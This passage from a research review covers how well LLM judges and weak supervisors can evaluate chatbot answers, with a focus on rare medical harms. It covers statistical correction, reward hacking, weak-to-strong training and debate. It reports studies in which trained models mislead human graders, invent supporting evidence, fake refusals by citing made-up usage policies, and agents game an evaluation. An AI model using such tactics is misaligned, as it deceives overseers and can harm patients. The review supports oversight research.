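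*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) cites a paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", whose title suggests a general limit. The formulas above give a similar result for rare harm. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but raises as many false alarms as there are harmful answers. It then makes as many errors as the chatbot, and can replace just under half of the expert labels. This matters for overseeing capable systems, because a judge that makes as many mistakes as the system it grades can't save much more than half of the experts' work.

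Experts can also label more answers on topics where the judge is unreliable, as long as the calculation weights each answer correctly. The savings are modest. The largest in Kim's examples was 12.9%, when R² was 0.8 on one kind of item and 0.1 on the other.

Developers can also use a small expert sample to train the judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes PrecepTron, a small model that got better at judging clinical reasoning after training on 93 physician-scored responses from just two cases. On real emergency-department cases, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging because Rouillard and colleagues thought 330 scored diagnoses were too few for training, but scoring clinical reasoning is a different task from detecting rare dangers. A developer who trains a judge this way still needs a separate expert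 sample to measure its remaining errors, because the judge will probably do better on the answers it was trained on.

### When the chatbot changes

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer may want to reuse them when a new version of the chatbot comes out. Whether this works depends on what has changed.

Suppose the judge still catches 60% of harmful answers and passes 95% of harmless ones, but the harm rate has fallen from 10% to 2%. The judge now flags 6.1% of answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives 2%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 5.6%, because it corrects for the average gap between judge and experts when harm was more common, and that gap has since changed. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

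Now suppose the harm rate is still 10%, but the new version's mistakes are subtler and the judge catches only 30% of them. The judge flags 7.5% of answers, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old sensitivity gives an estimated harm rate of 4.5%. The chatbot seems less than half as harmful as before, although it gives harmful answers just as often. This is a realistic risk, since newer models tend to make fewer obvious errors.

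Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case where reusing a judge's error rates made a comparison worse. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from a standard benchmark, and it was unreliable on both. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

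| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates made the wrong result more extreme, with a 95% interval (−49 to −19) that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but exaggerated the difference. Fiedler advises checking a judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and making weaker claims when they are poor or differ between models. When harm is being judged, experts should therefore grade a new sample whenever the chatbot or its users change substantially.

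### Cut-offs, confidence and deferral

Correcting the overall rate doesn't show which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. In the first example, a developer who knows that 9.1% of answers are harmful still doesn't know which ones. About 45 of the 100 answers the judge flagged are harmless, and about 36 of the 900 it passed are harmful.

If the judge gives a risk score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, the developer can choose a cut-off above which experts review the answer. The two judges compared in the opening section could be the same model with different cut-offs. One caught 20 of 50 harmful answers with 50 flags, and the more cautious one caught 45 with 140 flags. The lower cut-off would give experts 90 more answers to read and catch 25 more harmful ones, or one for every 3.6 extra reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the harms are.

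The developer should choose the cut-off on one set of expert labels and measure the judge's errors on another. If the same labels are used for both, the cut-off will partly fit chance features of that sample and look better than it is. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, a study of antibody tests, assumes that the test will reach its target specificity, which avoids splitting a small sample. This shortcut is risky when harm is rare, because even a small shortfall in specificity would badly distort the corrected rate.

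A score is easier to use if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often experts find harm. If a judge gives 400 answers a 10% chance of being harmful and experts find that 80 of them are, the developer can replace the 10% with 20%. This makes the score accurate on average, but it doesn't help the judge distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. If the judge overlooks the missing referral in the reply about the feverish baby, it may give that reply the same low score as thousands of harmless ones, and calibration would then raise or lower all of those scores together.

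Deferral means letting the judge decide only when it is confident. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a cheap judge passes comparisons it is unsure about to a stronger one. The method sets confidence cut-offs that guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. On a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding nearly 80% of the comparisons.

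That guarantee is useful for preferences, where guessing is right about 50% of the time. It would mean little for rare harm, because a judge that never flags anything would meet it. A developer would need a separate guarantee for harmful answers, which would require enough harmful examples to support it.

Deferral also depends on the judge being uncertain when it is wrong. Some judges Philipp and colleagues tested never abstained, so a developer may have to infer uncertainty from other signs. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) ranks verdicts by their risk of error, using measures such as how evenly a panel of judges is split. A unanimous panel gets the lowest risk on this measure, even if every judge has missed the same danger.

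Experts also need to read a random sample of the answers that the judge confidently passed. Reviewing only flagged or disputed answers would measure the false alarms and catch some of the harm, but it would not show how much harm the judge missed.

### Estimating errors without expert labels

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how accurate several raters are when nobody knows the true labels. It gives each rater their own sensitivity and specificity. It starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and then repeats two steps until the estimates barely change. The first step estimates the probability that each answer is harmful, given the votes and the current error rates. The second re-estimates the error rates and the overall harm rate from those probabilities.

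For example, suppose the current estimates are that 5% of answers are harmful and that three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. The first step gives these probabilities:

| Judges that flag the answer | Probability that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| One | 10% |
| Two | 76% |
| Three | 99% |

In the second step, an answer flagged by two judges counts as 0.76 of a harmful answer and 0.24 of a harmless one. A judge that often disagrees with these fractional labels gets a lower estimated accuracy, so its votes count for less in the next round.

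The method needs at least three raters for yes-or-no labels unless it has other information. Two raters produce four combinations of votes, too few to determine the five unknowns (the harm rate and two error rates for each rater). *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two models to classify comments in software, and supplied the missing information with 400 human labels and an assumption that the models were usually right.

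The method's main weakness is that it assumes raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that this assumption fits model judges poorly, because they share training data, designs and prompts. For example, if three judges were copies of one model that caught 60% of harmful answers, they would agree on everything, and the method would estimate that all three were perfect. Without expert labels, the method can't distinguish accurate judges that always agree from judges that all make the same mistakes. The method is therefore safer for combining judges that experts have already tested than for deciding whether to trust a judge.

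### Testing whether a model may replace a human rater

Some researchers want to know whether they can stop using human raters for a task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Set one human rater aside.
2. On each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts as a success for both.
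3. Test whether the model's success rate is significantly higher than the person's success rate minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of using a model.
4. Repeat this for every human rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. Allow the replacement if the model passes against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, who cost more. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features involving colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, two other features that raters use to assess possible melanoma.

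When harm is rare, the basic test can pass a useless judge. Suppose three physicians all flag the same 5 of 100 answers. A judge that never flags anything ties with each physician on 95 answers and loses on 5. Its success rate is 95%, compared with 100% for the physician. That difference is well within the margin of 0.2, so the judge passes against all three physicians. It would pass even with a margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing a judge of harm would need it or something similar.

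*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor test that compares a human panel's agreement before and after a model replaces one of its members. The test corrects for chance, so a judge that never flags harm would fail. It also works when different people rate different items, which is common when experts have little time. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with standard prompting and 95 with each model's best prompt. On one dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

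Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2, because a model answering at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Some of the psychiatrists' ratings in the study by Jafari and colleagues would therefore probably be unsuitable. No version of the test can detect errors that the people and the model share.

Researchers have begun to apply the original test to specialist answers. In *LEXam* (2025), a panel of model judges passed against all three legal experts with no margin. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. But the study tried about 56 combinations per criterion, and only 42% of all the combinations passed. Some may have passed by chance, so a developer should test the chosen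 combination again on new answers. Neither study measured whether an answer could hurt anyone.

### Counting rare harms

Every method that relies on expert labels needs a labeled sample with enough harmful answers. Suppose experts find ten harmful answers and the judge flags seven of them. The estimated sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 89%, so the judge could be missing anywhere from about 11% to 60% of harmful answers.

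If 2% of answers are harmful, experts would have to grade about 500 random answers to find ten harmful ones. Estimating the share of harmful answers that the judge catches to within about ten percentage points either way would take around 80 harmful answers, which means about 4,000 expert labels. Many studies have far fewer. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a validation of an automated safety test, three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations. If one in ten of those conversations were dangerous, the study would have only nine dangerous examples.

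The most severe harms are rarer still, partly because few questions give a chatbot the chance to cause them. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a finding that questions about suicide and self-harm make up less than 0.7% of medical benchmarks. A random sample of 500 benchmark questions would typically include at most three or four such questions, and the chatbot might answer them all safely.

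A small sample also can't rule out rare harm. If experts read 300 random answers that the judge passed and find none harmful, the true rate of harm among passed answers could still be about 1%. In a service that gives a million answers a day, that could mean thousands of harmful answers daily.

Developers can collect more examples by choosing high-risk questions or planting errors in good answers. Choosing high-risk questions works well if the developer reports the results for those questions separately or weights them by how often real users ask such questions. Planted errors are easy to produce in large numbers, but they only test how well a judge detects planted errors. A planted wrong dose may be easier to notice than one that follows from a chatbot's mistaken reasoning, and specificity measured on clean textbook answers may be higher than specificity on real ones.

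More labels also can't resolve disagreements among the experts. Even a perfect correction would only give the harm rate under the developer's chosen standard, and it would leave out any danger that all the experts had missed.

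## What happens when a model is trained on a weaker judge's scores

A developer can correct a judge's scores only if the judge's error rates stay roughly the same. Those rates may change if the developer also uses the scores to choose which answers users see or to train the chatbot, because both uses make overrated answers more common. The weak-judge problem is that a grader who knows less than the chatbot may be good enough to measure a fixed set of answers, but not to select answers or train the chatbot.

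### Choosing the highest-scored answer

Suppose a chatbot drafts several answers to each question and shows the user the one with the highest score. Each draft has a 5% chance of being a harmful answer that the judge ranks above every sound one. With n independent drafts, the chance that the user gets a harmful answer is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a judge badly overrates one answer in 20, and its errors are independent, the chance that it badly overrates at least one draft is 5% for one draft, 19% for four, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. A test on single answers would show only the 5% rate.

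Choosing the highest-scoring answer can also backfire even when the judge usually scores harmful answers lower. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models this selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. If scores follow bell curves, an incorrect answer can score highest when incorrect answers' scores vary more widely. For example, if 95% of answers are sound, with an average score of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5% are harmful, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring answer in a large enough sample will probably be harmful.

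| Answers scoring above | How common they are | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 2 | 3% |
| 8 | 1 in 40 | 13% |
| 9 | 1 in 400 | 47% |
| 10 | 1 in 3,000 | 91% |

The answers here become safer under mild selection but far more dangerous under strong selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by this kind of turning point, after which stronger selection keeps raising the judge's score while true quality falls.

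A random sample of 500 answers would contain only about one that scored above 9, so it could easily miss the problem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead uses labelled answers to check the top of the judge's ranking and set a safe number of drafts.

### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. If the scores come from people, or from a "reward model" trained to predict people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

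*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. One model read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether the model they were judging had been through RLHF.

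For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on ratings of similar answers and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because the students tended to rely on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
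| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after RLHF, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong programs that the students rejected fell from about 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer on each one. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the students' tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

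The reading results are weaker evidence than they first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passages. The reward could therefore favour only answers that sounded right, and the model being trained had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

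Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, gave both it and its reward model the full passages, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. They re-ran only the version with Chatbot Arena votes and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, a milder form of the same fault cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this fault explained most of the programming result.

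In a reply included in the forum version, Wen and colleagues argue that withholding the full passage from the reward model was realistic, because people with little time can't check a long passage either. That is a fair description of a weak judge, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the model being trained. None of these training runs tested the most worrying case, in which the model knows the answer and the judge can't check it, because each run gave the full passage either to both or to neither.

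### Judges that look equally good before training

A test on fixed answers may not show how a judge will perform in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated one model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others didn't, but on fixed answers the two kinds agreed with the gold standard to a fairly similar degree.

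When models were trained on scores from judges that didn't reason, their scores from those judges kept rising, but their gold-standard scores eventually fell. Models trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold-standard scores, but partly by manipulating the scoring. A small Llama model learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that the request violated, and then declare its refusal appropriate. This worked even though the judges' instructions included a rule against answers written to manipulate the score. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which chose this model's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons on a creative writing test.

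### Medical answers trained on rubrics

Researchers have also begun to train medical models on rubrics, using a model judge's total score as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They used three frontier models as the reference.

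Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reference on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly marked 10.3% as met. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the reference scores soon levelled off. At first, all three reference models rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, and by the end 65%. When the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the reference on 92.1% of criteria, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

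In about a third of these errors, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related failure called "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to an answer that lacks the required information or action. A model trained on such a judge's scores can therefore learn to score well without including what is required.

Better judging solved only part of the problem. When a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the reference models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions if they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Such training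 could therefore reduce harms of omission while adding harms of commission.

Training on a weaker judge's scores can also lead a model to bury the most important advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. One score used question-specific criteria similar to those in training, and the other used criteria that physicians had agreed on but that were not used in training.

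| | Question-specific criteria | Physicians' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of all criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the sum wrote about 10,900 characters in reply to a message that said only "My baby has a fever". The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

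Adding up the points lets easy ones make up for a missed essential one. In a check on 300 cases before training, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming a relevant item without discussing it raised it by 7.3. All-or-nothing groups give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. The reply about the feverish baby, which scored 0.50 under the earlier rubric, would score zero if all the criteria formed one group.

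Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, but the model still did much worse on the physicians' criteria than before training. Shorter answers barely helped, so length wasn't the main cause. But length can distort comparisons between models. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses an adjustment that lowers the scores of answers over 2,000 characters and raises those of shorter ones. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B scored 25 after the adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would have led by about 42 to 39, estimated from the models' average answer lengths.

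Neither training study had clinicians rate the answers before and after training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a model to apply the physicians' criteria. But the same model produced both scores, so a change in judge can't explain why one rose and the other fell. Two models that compared the medical answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained version, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. The same kind of training improved creative writing, so it doesn't always make answers worse.

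### Learning more than the judge knows

There is also evidence that a strong model can outperform a weak supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker models. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and a strong model is right 75% of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% with a method that let it confidently disagree with those labels. But strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, the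 task most like judging answers.

A strong model may already be able to do the task, so the weak labels only need to show which task to do. How well this works depends on the kind of errors in the labels. Suppose a training set includes 1,000 replies about feverish young babies that don't mention a doctor. If a judge mislabels a random 20% of them, 800 are still labeled "harmful", and the model can learn that these replies should refer the baby to a doctor. If a second judge doesn't know this rule, it labels all 1,000 "safe", and the model learns that no referral is needed. The second judge could be just as accurate overall if it made fewer mistakes on other questions.

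Burns and colleagues found that students became much more accurate than their labels when the labels contained random errors, but improved little when they could easily predict the supervisor's errors. In an extreme test, the researchers put the weak label into the question itself, and the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even with ordinary weak labels, some students improved at first and then began to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

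Model judges that overlook omissions, reward length or share each other's mistakes make systematic errors, so the optimistic result may not extend to judging harm. Burns and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning. Their student models learned from labels on fixed examples and didn't write new answers to earn high scores from the supervisor.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), shows that the supervisor's quality limits the student model's performance, and warns against training too long on weak labels. As a partial remedy, *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to predict which weak labels are reliable, and discards the rest. For rare harms, the correct labels would need to include examples of the dangers the judge misses.

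*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared human researchers with AI agents on a chat-preference task. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of nine AI agents at Anthropic, running Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97% in five days. However, the models being trained were small, and when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement of 0.5 points was within the margin of error. The agents also gamed the evaluation. On maths problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak labels.

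### Whether rubrics, audits and new judges limit the damage

A careful developer wouldn't rely on one fixed judge. Experts could write the rubrics and check new answers during training, and the developer could change judges partway through. The evidence suggests that each of these measures helps, but none is enough alone.

The medical studies trained models on largely machine-generated rubrics, so they don't directly test training on physician-written ones. But HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are similarly imbalanced, with about 76% of their weight on things to include. Expert rubrics may be more useful if developers keep them out of training and use them for testing, as *Health-SCORE* (2026) does. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the held-out criteria revealed a loss that the usual score didn't show.

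Developers can also improve or vary the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each step so the model can't adapt to a fixed list. This can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric, however.

In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, using a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. But the stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker one, only about a seventh as often, so switching between such judges may not expose those mistakes. The fake refusals that Liu and colleagues found also succeeded with more than one judge.

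Adjusting the judge's instructions has limits too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it found wording that the judge scored more highly. The developers then tried to refine a judge of code quality, but their changes fitted the ten cases used for tuning rather than human judgement in general.

Human audits have caught some gaming of the scores. During the training of *Doctor-R1* (2025), a medical model, researchers read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day and noticed that the model was repeating empathetic phrases to raise its empathy score. Repetition is easy to see, but noticing a missing referral takes medical knowledge. A sample of 50 could also easily miss a rare flaw.

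Experts need to audit a model from early in training, not just at the end, because most of the damage can happen in the first steps. In one set of runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 training steps and ended at 23.8.

Automatic warning signs could help developers decide when to call in experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the model was to write rubric-guided answers when it could and couldn't see the rubric. This measure stopped improving at about the same time as the reference scores, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to identify when gaming began and test ways to detect it.

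Experts who respond to such a warning still need enough time and knowledge to recognize when a persuasive answer is wrong. The students in the 2024 RLHF study knew Python and could run the programs, but after the model had been trained, they accepted nearly half of its wrong ones.

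## Debate, critiques and other help for a weak judge

A weak judge may do better if another model argues against the answer, lists its faults or divides it into smaller pieces, because the judge then has less to work out alone. Researchers need a way to tell whether this help made the judge more accurate or only more confident.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra sketched such a test in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design called sandwiching. The model is more capable at the task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts use the model to produce answers or judgements without the experts' help. The experts then review the result and compare it with what they achieve by supervising the model themselves. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive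 Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who commission software they can't check, and measures a method's success by how much of the gap between the non-experts' and experts' results remains.

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered two sets of hard questions while chatting with a language model. They did better than either they or the model did alone. Like many later studies, the experiment used an existing answer key in place of experts.

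Medicine suits this design because a current chatbot knows more medicine than a lay grader, physicians can still judge most of its answers, and benchmarks such as NOHARM already contain physicians' ratings. A researcher could let lay graders question a model about the reply to the feverish baby's parent and then compare their verdicts with the physicians'. The design works less well where experts disagree, as the psychiatrists did about suicide, because a poor result may reflect the choice of expert. It also stops working on questions where chatbots outperform physicians, because nobody can check the result.

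### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems in 2018. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a question with one right and one wrong answer, and don't tell the judge which is which.
2. They assign each answer to a debater. The two debaters are usually copies of the same model.
3. Both debaters write an argument. In later rounds, each reads the other's earlier arguments and responds.
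4. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the debate and chooses an answer.
5. The researchers compare the choice with the correct answer.

In the fever example, the debate might be about whether the reply is safe to send. One debater would argue that it is. The other could argue that the baby needs emergency care because of her age, and quote a guideline that says so. A lay judge wouldn't need to know this rule beforehand, but would have to decide whether to believe it.

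Researchers compare debate with an unaided judge and often with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the model would score 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position. But chatbots are usually right more than half the time, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, so an improvement over the unaided judge is more convincing.

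### Missing texts and missing knowledge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made their judges weaker by hiding from them a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words that the debaters could read. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked the quotations that matched it exactly.

| Judge | Unaided | One adviser | Debate |
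|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap. Khan and colleagues also had the debaters write several drafts and submit the most persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because it helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern when more skilled human debaters replaced AI ones.

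*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. When only the debaters could read an article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than unaided, although letting the judge read the article worked better still. On text-only tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as maths, logic and graduate-level science, debate improved GPT-3.5's accuracy (p = 0.037) but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than without it.

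These models are old, but the difference between tasks has a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on them. One verified quotation can settle the dispute when the judge lacks a text, but a judge that lacks knowledge or reasoning skill may have no way to choose between two confident arguments. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

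In medical answers, debate should help lay judges most with dangers that a trusted source states plainly. For example, the rule about fever in young babies is in published guidelines, which a debater can quote and a lay judge can look up. Debate should help less with deciding whether a patient's vague symptoms need urgent attention, because that takes clinical judgement and can't be settled by a quotation.

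The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the model argued for the answer it had picked as correct. When one model advised the judges, they tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected somewhat more correct ones.

### Lay judges in recent experiments

People often already have an opinion on the question they are judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 lay people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued using reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to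 60.0%.

The single adviser's effect on people who disagreed with it explains much of this result. The adviser was more persuasive when it was right, changing the minds of 75% of participants who were wrong. But when it was wrong, it still talked 51% of the participants who were right out of their answers.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each lay person either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser.

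The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but it's weaker evidence than it seems. The percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 people, so its true final accuracy could be between about 47% and 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. This group also started ten points below the adviser group, which gave it more room to improve. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, with more weight given to confident ones, was more accurate, at 65.3%.

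Carro and colleagues also tested model judges, most of which already knew many of the answers.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it supplies missing information than when it has to change an existing belief. If so, it would be more useful for lay graders who have never heard of a danger than for those who share a mistaken belief, such as the participants in Bangalore who expected antibiotics for a cold.

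Debate may also make it easier to tell which verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts people gave with at least 75% confidence, 65% remained, and 94% of those were correct. In Carro and colleagues' study, the same cut-off raised accuracy only from 61% to 74%. A developer could send the less confident verdicts to an expert, but on unfamiliar science many of the confident ones would still be wrong.

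The best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of competing in a debate. For one pair of advisers, this did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges but 2.8% to 3.7% worse with stronger ones.

No judge in these experiments had to decide whether an answer could hurt someone. The judges chose between two stated answers, whereas someone grading the fever reply has to notice what it leaves out.

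### Critiques and their false alarms

A critique is simpler than a debate. A model lists possible flaws in an answer, and the judge decides whether to accept the objections. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries without taking them much longer. The largest increase was in comments about points the summary should have included.

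This is encouraging for finding omissions, but a reader can confirm that a summary left out a point by checking the source text. A lay grader told that a reply left out a dangerous drug interaction has nothing comparable to check unless the critic also provides a reliable source.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in code. People wrote much more comprehensive critiques with its help than without it, but CriticGPT's own critiques contained many more invented problems and trivial complaints than people's. Teams of a person and CriticGPT produced fewer of these than CriticGPT alone, presumably because people removed some of them. The researchers could also adjust how CriticGPT searched for faults so that it caught more bugs, but this led to more false alarms.

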